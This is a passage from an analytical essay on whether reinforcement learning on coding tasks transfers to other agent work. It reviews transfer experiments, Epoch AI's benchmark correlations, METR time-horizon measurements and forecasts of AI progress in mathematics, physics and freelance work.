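Switching off thinking could have hidden some transfer. In the finished V3.2, thinking adds 1.0 point on SWE-bench Verified, 3.1 on τ²-Bench, 7.3 on MCP-Universe and 11.5 on MCP-Mark. If software practice mainly improves the reasoning between tool calls, a test without that reasoning would miss most of the benefit. But the general-task run produced large gains with thinking off too, so the lack of thinking can't be the whole explanation.

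Scale might matter too, since Xiaomi used about five times as many software tasks as DeepSeek lists, but I think the choice of test matters more. Web and terminal tasks leave an agent free to explore, while τ²-Bench requires it to follow a company's rules and use the company's functions, so a model could easily get better at one and not the other.

Amazon's results support DeepSeek on the value of practising with varied tools. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained a 106-billion-parameter model in stages. After a stage with about 2,000 invented tool-use tasks, its score rose from 74.0% to 83.8% on the retail section of τ²-Bench and from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use. The next stage, with about 4,000 coding-agent tasks, added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.4 on Terminal-Bench, while scores for mathematics and instruction following changed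 by no more than half a point.

Chang and colleagues didn't rerun the two tool-use tests right after the coding-agent stage, so they didn't measure its effect directly. The finished model scored 45.3% on MCP-Atlas, about 2.5 points higher than before that stage, but by then it had also been trained on search and human preferences. The coding stage at least did no lasting damage. Limited computing power kept it short, and a longer run might have had a larger effect, good or bad.

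They train on general tool use before coding and search because they think it teaches the basics of planning, making well-formed calls, reading the results and recovering from errors. The usual argument for code is the reverse, that training on software teaches general skills that also help with work like customer service. The results so far favor their order, but training on code may still have a modest benefit that nobody has measured well.

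Habits learned from coding might hurt performance in some settings. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often kept rechecking its work on MCP-Mark's GitHub and browser tasks until it ran out of context. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on many kinds of tasks, so code may not be the cause, though Cognition's coding model developed the same habit.

### Agents that practised shopping, searching and games

Studies outside software can show how much training an agent in one environment usually helps it in others, though not what training on code teaches. Xi and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model in each of five environments, then tested every copy in all five. The table gives the changes, in points, for their 7-billion-parameter model. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine. In TextCraft the agent makes items from recipes, in ALFWorld it does household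 chores described in text, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

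The average gain is 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere, a transfer ratio of 0.08. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio is 0.07. Both ratios are very close to those for the software-trained Qwen3-32B on search and websites. The comparison is crude because the models and tests differ, but it provides no evidence that training on software transfers unusually well to other tasks.

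The largest transfer was from SearchQA to shopping, which makes sense because both environments require the same skills, used in much the same way. Before training, the agent typed the customer's entire request into the shop's search box and got useless results. The copy trained on SearchQA had learned to search for a few key details and pick the relevant facts out of long pages.

The largest loss, a drop in the agent's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%, looks like an interface problem. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. WebShop has no such list, and they found that the agent could no longer reliably produce valid actions there.

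The smaller model's results count against that plausible explanation. After the same BabyAI training, the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose by 13.1 points. Its ALFWorld score fell by 8.7 points, while the larger model's rose slightly. If dependence on listed actions were the main cause, both models should have done worse on WebShop. Perhaps only the larger model learned to depend on listed actions, but each model was trained only once, so the difference could also be luck.

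Environments also differ in how easily an agent can recover from a mismatch. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that knows how to find a mug but phrases the command badly gets no hint about what to change. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is why so few of the other copies improved there.

Weak transfer needn't be a serious problem for developers who can build the right environments, because it seems possible to add skills to an agent one after another. When Xi and colleagues trained their WebShop agent further on TextCraft, it scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly higher than a copy trained only on TextCraft (80.9%), and its WebShop score barely changed (86.5% to 86.3%).

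### Why unpractised skills decline

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* found worse results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory, and its scores in environments it wasn't trained on usually fell. Training on ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas in Xi and colleagues' experiment it raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points.

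Part of the difference may come from how firmly each model had learned the skills it already had. The Llama model scored close to zero on WebShop until 20 steps of RL there raised its score to 34.4%, and training on household chores then undid much of that gain. A model that learned customer service shortly before a long coding run could lose that skill in the same way.

One remedy was to add irrelevant detail to the training environment. A room in ALFWorld, for example, might contain a monitor showing a random shopping page. The agent then has to work out what matters instead of relying on the environment's fixed look. With distractions like this added to WebShop training, the model averaged 17.7% on the other three environments, compared with 13.3% without them and 18.0% before training. In all six comparisons, the distractions reduced the average loss on other environments but never turned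 it into a gain. So this evidence suggests that rich environments help a model keep its other abilities more than improve them, which is a weaker benefit than supporters of software training have in mind.

Earlier exposure to an environment also reduced how much the model's score there fell after RL on a different one. A second starting model had gone through SFT that included attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. After RL on Sokoban, its WebShop score fell by 4.3 points, compared with 19.4 for the model without that SFT. The researchers hadn't filtered the SFT attempts for success, so the model was learning what the environment looks like and how it responds at least as much as how to shop well. But on Sokoban, which the SFT data left out, the second model lost 5.1 points after WebShop training, while the first lost nothing.

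Differences in SFT data matter for the disagreement between Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Both laboratories use SFT data that cover agent tasks, and the coverage probably influences whether later code training seems to help, hurt or do nothing. Two identical coding runs could have different effects on τ²-Bench scores if the models had earlier been trained on different data.

Reasoning before each action made an even larger difference. After ALFWorld training, the second model scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it, though it learned the household tasks well both ways. An agent that acts without reasoning can succeed by memorizing what works in one environment. The model trained without reasoning was also tested without it, so some of the gap may be because the tests are harder that way.

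### Missing skill or unfamiliar interface

If a model's customer service score doesn't improve after RL on code, the model may not have learned anything useful for customer service. Or it may have learned something useful, such as keeping track of every requirement, but fail to use it because the tools, prompts or expected answer format are unfamiliar. In that case, a little practice with the interface would raise the score.

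The second kind of failure does occur. Some models learn to repair software through a fixed sequence of steps, without choosing which tools to use. *SkyRL-Agent* tested two of them, Kimi-Dev and SWE-Swiss, in an ordinary agent loop. Both struggled to follow the instructions for calling tools and scored far below their published results, though they had not lost their ability to repair software. Even DeepSWE, which had been trained as an agent, scored 36.4% in the new loop, compared with 42.2% in its developers' own tests.

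Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes more carefully in *Hybrid-Gym*, using experiments on coding agents. They trained models by SFT on a stronger model's work, so their results may not apply fully to RL. In one task, the agent finds a function from a description and writes a plan for fixing it as a comment in the code. Training on this task improved the repair of real issues. The benefit collapsed when they changed the data so that the agent gave the same plan in a message. The agent had still practised searching and planning, but not delivering its work as an edit.

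They also tried the reverse, placing short contest-style problems inside a dummy repository so that the agent used the same tools and harness as for real repairs. That barely helped either, because the agent never had to explore anything. It seems that an agent needs both practice at the skill and some way of using it in the new setting.

In the same experiments, transfer sometimes failed even between software tasks. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one collection of bug fixes raised its repair score from 7.0% to 20.6%, but lowered its score at writing tests that reproduce a bug from 9.0% to 2.8%. A second collection of fixes also lowered the test-writing score, while a third raised it slightly, to 10.6%. If bug fixing doesn't reliably help with writing tests, it's unsurprising when it does little for airline bookings. But the type of task alone may not explain the drops, since the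 third collection also consisted of bug fixes.

*Playing with Fire* changes the harness but keeps the subject the same: Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The three harnesses differ in how much of the game's state the model must work out for itself. A model with 4 billion parameters improved greatly in the harnesses it trained with, but not in an unfamiliar one that required basic knowledge of the game. A 120-billion-parameter model, which initially played better, improved in every harness it hadn't trained with.

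The researchers conclude that gains from RL carry over to a different harness only if the model was fairly competent before RL. That would help explain why small models transfer so little. It doesn't settle the disagreement between the laboratories, because DeepSeek's model showed no benefit despite being the larger of the two. Competence at the particular task may matter more than size, though, and in the Hanabi experiment the larger models were also the more competent ones.

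After the researchers trained the small Hanabi model on 10,000 puzzles about what each player could know, its pass@8 on hard logic problems unrelated to the game rose from 0.15 to 0.37, and then to 0.61 after more Hanabi training. Later training that started from the puzzle-trained model also needed roughly half as many steps to reach the original model's level of reward. So training can help a model learn something new faster even when it doesn't improve the first attempt. No experiment described here tests whether coding RL does this for customer service, and tests like DeepSeek's would not detect the benefit if it did.

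### An experiment to separate the two

Some invented numbers show why the final score isn't enough. Suppose that the starting model uses a shop's tools correctly in 60% of attempts and succeeds in half of those. After coding RL, it uses the tools correctly in only 50% of attempts, because it keeps trying to run shell commands, but it succeeds in 60% of those:

- before: 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%
- after: 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%

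The model has become better at customer service but worse at using this interface, so its score hasn't changed. Developers could start to separate these effects by counting invalid tool calls in the records they already have. The count wouldn't be conclusive, because the attempts with correct calls may also be the easier ones.

A better test would run the starting model and the code-trained model on the same customer-service tasks in two forms. In one, the agent would call the shop's functions as usual. In the other, it would run each function as a small program from the shell, including one that sends a message to the customer. The records, rules and simulated customer would stay the same.

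| Change through the shell | Change through the shop's functions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The skill transfers, and the new interface is no obstacle |
| Improves | No change | The skill transfers, but the new interface hides it |
| No change | No change | Software practice taught little that helps with customers |
| No change | Improves | Probably chance, or a fault in one version of the test |

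The shell version favours the code-trained model, so an improvement there might mean only that the model has become better at using a shell. To check, researchers could give both models brief practice on trivial tasks in each interface, such as looking up a single order, until both make valid calls almost every time. If the code-trained model is still ahead on the real tasks, it has learned something about doing the work. Testing the same tasks in different harnesses is already practical. *ReTerm* did it with four harnesses on Terminal-Bench, although all of its tasks were command-line work.

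Training a third copy on general tool tasks, with the same number of rollouts, would show whether code helps more than the obvious alternative. After the first round of tests, all three models should train on customer service to show whether they learn it at different speeds.

In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three separate agents from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the same settings and all their tools connected through MCP. The success rate rose from about 11% to 43% in software, from 22% to 52% in web research, and from 48% to 55% in general tool use. All three agents also learned to investigate for longer before finishing, a habit that might transfer between domains. But Luo and colleagues were testing their training system and measured each agent only in its own domain. Running each agent on the other two kinds of task would test for transfer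 without further training.

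## What fast coding progress says about progress elsewhere

The strongest models have improved quickly at physics, mathematics and freelance work while improving at programming. Yet in the experiments of Chen and colleagues and *SkyRL-Agent*, each point gained in code from coding RL brought at most about 0.2 points in mathematics or other agent work. Both can be true because transfer is only one of at least four reasons why coding and other abilities might rise together.

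### Four reasons for abilities to rise together

Coding and other abilities can also improve together because they share causes. A developer that pretrains on better data or uses more computing power gets a model that is better at both code and chemistry. Developers also train on other subjects directly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train separate specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, agentic coding and search, then trained one model on their outputs. A final RL stage combined reasoning, agent work and human preferences. A new model that beats its predecessor at both code and search may therefore have improved without any transfer between the two.

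Agents also do other work by writing code. A short program can total a spreadsheet, solve a physicist's equations or draw an animation, so an agent that programs better gets better results even if it has learned nothing about finance or physics.

Finally, models that program well help researchers build the next models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a heavily redacted study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Faster research could improve any ability researchers work on, including those that have little to do with code.

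Transfer experiments test only transfer. A good one compares two copies of a model that differ in their coding practice and nothing else, so both copies share the same pretraining, the same other RL and the same state of research. That design deliberately removes common causes and faster research. Most of the mathematics tests also gave the model no way to run a program, which removes code as a tool. (Agent tests are less clean. When *ReTerm*'s terminal-trained agent improved at spreadsheets, it could have been using better code, better habits or both.)

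An invented example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that between two versions of a model, coding rises by 20 points and some other domain by 15, and that experiments put the transfer ratio at 0.15:

- gain from transfer: 20 × 0.15 = 3 points
- gain from everything else: 15 − 3 = 12 points

The 3-point estimate is generous, because the ratio applies only to coding gains that come from coding RL. If better pretraining produced half of the 20 points, transfer would account for 1.5. Coding can still be a good indicator of general progress without causing much of it. If the ratio were zero, the other domain would still have risen by 12 points, so someone who watched only the coding score would have been right to expect a large improvement elsewhere.

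But such an indicator fails when its causes change. Suppose the developer now spends its whole budget on more coding RL, and coding rises by another 10 points. A forecaster who saw the other domain gain 0.75 points for each point in coding (15 ÷ 20) would expect it to gain 7.5 more, but transfer from coding would add only 1.5.

### One common factor across benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model ranks higher if it does better on harder tests. One number can summarize so many tests only because their scores tend to move together. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different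 categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore almost as informative about its rank in mathematics as about its rank on another coding test.

Epoch AI warns that these figures depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. An example with six invented models, ranked from weakest (1) to strongest (6), shows how strong this effect can be.

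| Model | Year | Coding rank | Mathematics rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2024 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2025 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 2025 | 6 | 5 |

In every year, the model that is better at coding is worse at math. But each model's two ranks differ by only 1, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median for two tests of the same subject. This correlation is still useful for forecasting the next few years, since a forecaster wants to know whether abilities rise together over time. But it is seriously misleading for someone who wants to choose between two current models, or to know whether extra work on code would help with anything else.

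Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further by using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 0.29 for a test of code editing in several languages and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the first component look somewhat stronger than it is.

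The second component was only borderline significant, but it was easy to interpret. It gave positive weights to tests of agents using computers and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic. The five that scored lowest were all made by OpenAI.

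Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on everything, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

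The transfer experiments are better evidence on this question, though Epoch AI doesn't discuss them. If one ability determined performance on every task and coding RL raised it, performance in mathematics and customer service should rise too. In models that already reason well, it mostly hasn't. A defender of the deep world could reply that pretraining builds the underlying ability and RL only tunes its use, which is close to the elicitation view. The theory could then still be true, but a large coding gain from RL would no longer be a sign that the underlying ability had grown.

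Epoch AI's index and METR's measurements both show progress speeding up in 2024, but some of this agreement may also come from the tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that benchmark makers choose their tests partly in response to what current models can do, and argues that a shared fault in measurement could explain the shared speedup.

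### Time horizons in software and elsewhere

METR instead measures ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other kinds of work from nine existing benchmarks.

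Software, competition mathematics and science questions had similar horizons, roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

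The results suggest that progress in coding is a better guide to how fast models improve in other domains than to how capable they are there, though in driving it wasn't a good guide to either. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. But many of the task lengths were estimated rather than timed, and all the data except Tesla's came from benchmarks. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through RL. The benchmarks hardly tested the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

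METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes similar exponential trends at very different levels. By May 2026, it also carried a warning that the software tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities kept growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports. Models did worse when the work depended on judgement. Asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

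Judgement may be improving in the same way as coding, but at an earlier stage. Computer use looked far behind coding in early 2025, and the best models now score between 80% and 89% on a later version of one of the tests METR used. A single round of judgement tasks can show how large the gap is, but not whether it is closing. Judgement differs from computer use, though, because developers can automatically check whether an agent booked the right flight but not whether a research idea is valuable, which may take months to become clear.

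How far the software trend should spread also depends on its causes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI speeding up its own development, uses METR's figure of one doubling in horizons every 131 days since 2023, or about 6.9-fold growth per year. It cites an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and computing power for the rest. On that estimate, algorithms multiply horizons by about 2.4 each year and computing power by about 2.8.

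On this estimate, more than half of the progress in software comes from computing power, which isn't specific to software. The split is uncertain, with a range of 31% to 71% for the algorithmic share. Computing power helps other domains only if developers use it there, and a growing budget for coding RL would also count as computing power.

### Freelance work, physics and mathematics

Some of the largest recent gains are in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

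Between those two versions, scores on Anthropic's two tests of agentic coding rose by 16.7 and 13.6 points. At the ratio of 0.15 from the invented example, transfer would explain 2 to 2.5 points of the 23.4-point gain in freelance work. This is a crude estimate, since nobody has measured a transfer ratio for this model or this test. But transfer could explain the whole gain only if the ratio were at least 1.4, far above any reliable measurement. The model's use of code as a tool could explain more of the gain. Anthropic describes the model using code to make simulations, animations and educational videos with sound, which are the sort of work clients pay freelancers for.

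Physics is a clearer case of agents doing other work through programs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. It worked in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, where it could write and run scripts and search the web. In several cases where its answer first looked wrong, the mistake was in the human expert's solution.

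One problem about black holes asks for a quantity called the Page time in four dimensions. A paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, and the agent has to adapt the equations, write a program that solves them numerically, and handle the points where they become singular. This required GPT-6 Astra to be good at both physics and programming. Some weaker models got the physics wrong by using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, and others could presumably make programming mistakes in the numerical work.

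Chandra and colleagues also ran the agents without web search. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, so it has evidently memorized much of the literature. However, it still had its local tools in that test. A third version with no way to run code would show how much of the result depends on programming.

Chandra and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the score because all the problems apply known techniques to new cases. A physicist reaches a calculation like this only late in a project, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck. They link this to the lack of major breakthroughs by agents in theoretical physics, though they say they can't quantify it.

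AI has contributed to breakthroughs in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. According to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 of the top 300 open problems in djbinder's analysis in 2026, while people alone resolved seven. That article equates the last six months of progress with about 25 years of earlier research.

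A count of successes doesn't show how often models fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. About 63% of those results were full solutions, and many of the others covered special cases. That is a very large output for mathematics. The success rate is low by the standards of software benchmarks, but the problems are much harder.

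All four reasons could apply to mathematics. Developers train on it directly, because a computer can check many of the answers. Computing power and better pretraining also help. Code is part of the work too, since 42% of the OpenAI results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Better research methods may also have contributed. Coding RL improved mathematics only a little in strong small models, so direct training and common causes seem more likely than transfer to explain most of the progress.

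None of these results isolates the effect of coding RL. To do that, a lab would have to train a second copy of one of these models without coding RL, and none has published such a comparison at this scale.

### Models with uneven abilities

A model's strength in code does not guarantee equal strength in other work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s comparison table, from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strong in code and weaker elsewhere. The table below gives, in percent, the scores that Anthropic published a year later. Its last column compares how the five models rank on each test with how they rank on FrontierSWE, a test of software engineering.

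| Benchmark | Type of work | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Rank correlation with FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Agentic coding | 69.9 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Agentic coding | 49.1 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 0.90 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 74.6 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 0.90 |
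| Chartography | Reading charts | 73.4 | 44.8 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 0.70 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 0.30 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Using a computer | 89.3 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 0.30 |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 0.10 |

Fable 5.2 leads on every test but one, as we would expect if the scores share a strong common factor. The other models are less consistent. GPT-6 Astra is 3.2 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on FrontierSWE but 9.2 points behind on knowledge work and 10.5 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many subjects. Gemini 4 Carbon comes fourth of five on both coding tests and first on business workflows.

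The correlations seem lower than Epoch AI's because these models are all recent, which is the reason Epoch AI gave. Scores on scientific research correlate with software engineering scores as strongly as scores on the second coding test do. Agents in the research benchmark work from a terminal, so they probably do much of the science by writing programs. Business workflows, computer use and knowledge work correlate only weakly with software engineering. Writing programs doesn't explain the result for chart reading, where the correlation is 0.70 even though the models had no tools.

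I put little weight on any single figure in that column. With five models, a random order would give a correlation of 0.90 or more about 4% of the time, and a strong relationship could easily produce a low value. The models also ran at different effort settings, and Gemini's FrontierCode score comes from medium effort. The two coding tests rank GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 in opposite orders.

Comparisons between companies are hard to interpret because their models differ in everything from pretraining data to safety filters. It would be more informative to compare a model specialized for code, such as one of OpenAI's Codex models, with the general model built from the same pretraining. If the specialized model were better only at software, its extra training would have transferred little. If it were also better at knowledge work, that would be some of the best evidence for transfer in a large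 model, provided the developer disclosed what else differed between the two.

### What forecasters make of it

Two forecasters can agree that coding RL transfers poorly and still expect very different things from the next few years.

Optimists about general progress can point out that advances in computing power, pretraining and research, which improve models at coding and other tasks, show no sign of stopping. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit in principle to training models on nearly everything, and expects broad improvement for as long as growth and investment fund it. On this view, weak transfer from coding makes progress elsewhere more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Coding remains a useful early signal of that progress because both depend on the same advances.

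Forecasters have also tended to expect too little. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model released soon afterwards already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative. If the unexpected progress came from causes that also affect other kinds of work, predictions for that work based on the software trend would probably have been too cautious as well. If it came from extra coding RL, only the software forecasts would have been wrong.

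The strongest reason to expect better coding to improve other abilities is that it could speed up AI research. Suppose AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress without changing the growth of computing power. Using the 46% estimate, yearly growth in the logarithm of the time horizon would rise from 1.93 to 2.82, and the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 90. This large speedup would not require coding skill to transfer directly to anything else. Whether models also improved at law or nursing would depend on what researchers chose to improve and whether they could measure success in those fields.

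Sceptics doubt that models good at coding could spread progress to other areas by speeding up AI research. RL has worked best where a computer can check the result, and METR's latest tasks suggest that models remain weak where it can't. One of those tasks, designing evaluations, is part of AI research, so poor judgement could slow that research down. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

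Sceptics can also point to Epoch AI's observation that developers invest heavily in specialized training data, including RL environments for particular industries. A company that expected coding practice to improve its model's accountancy would have less reason to pay for accountancy tasks. This spending isn't conclusive evidence, because direct training could be worth the money even when transfer is good, but it fits with DeepSeek and Xiaomi training separate specialists.

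I think fast progress in coding is convincing evidence of progress in work that a computer can check or that an agent can do largely through programs, but much weaker evidence for work that depends on judgement. METR could test this by giving future models the same open-ended tasks. If scores on those tasks start to rise as fast as scores on software tasks, the gap was mostly a delay, as it was for computer use. If software horizons keep doubling but the evaluations that models design are still of no use to METR, forecasters should stop inferring general progress from coding scores.
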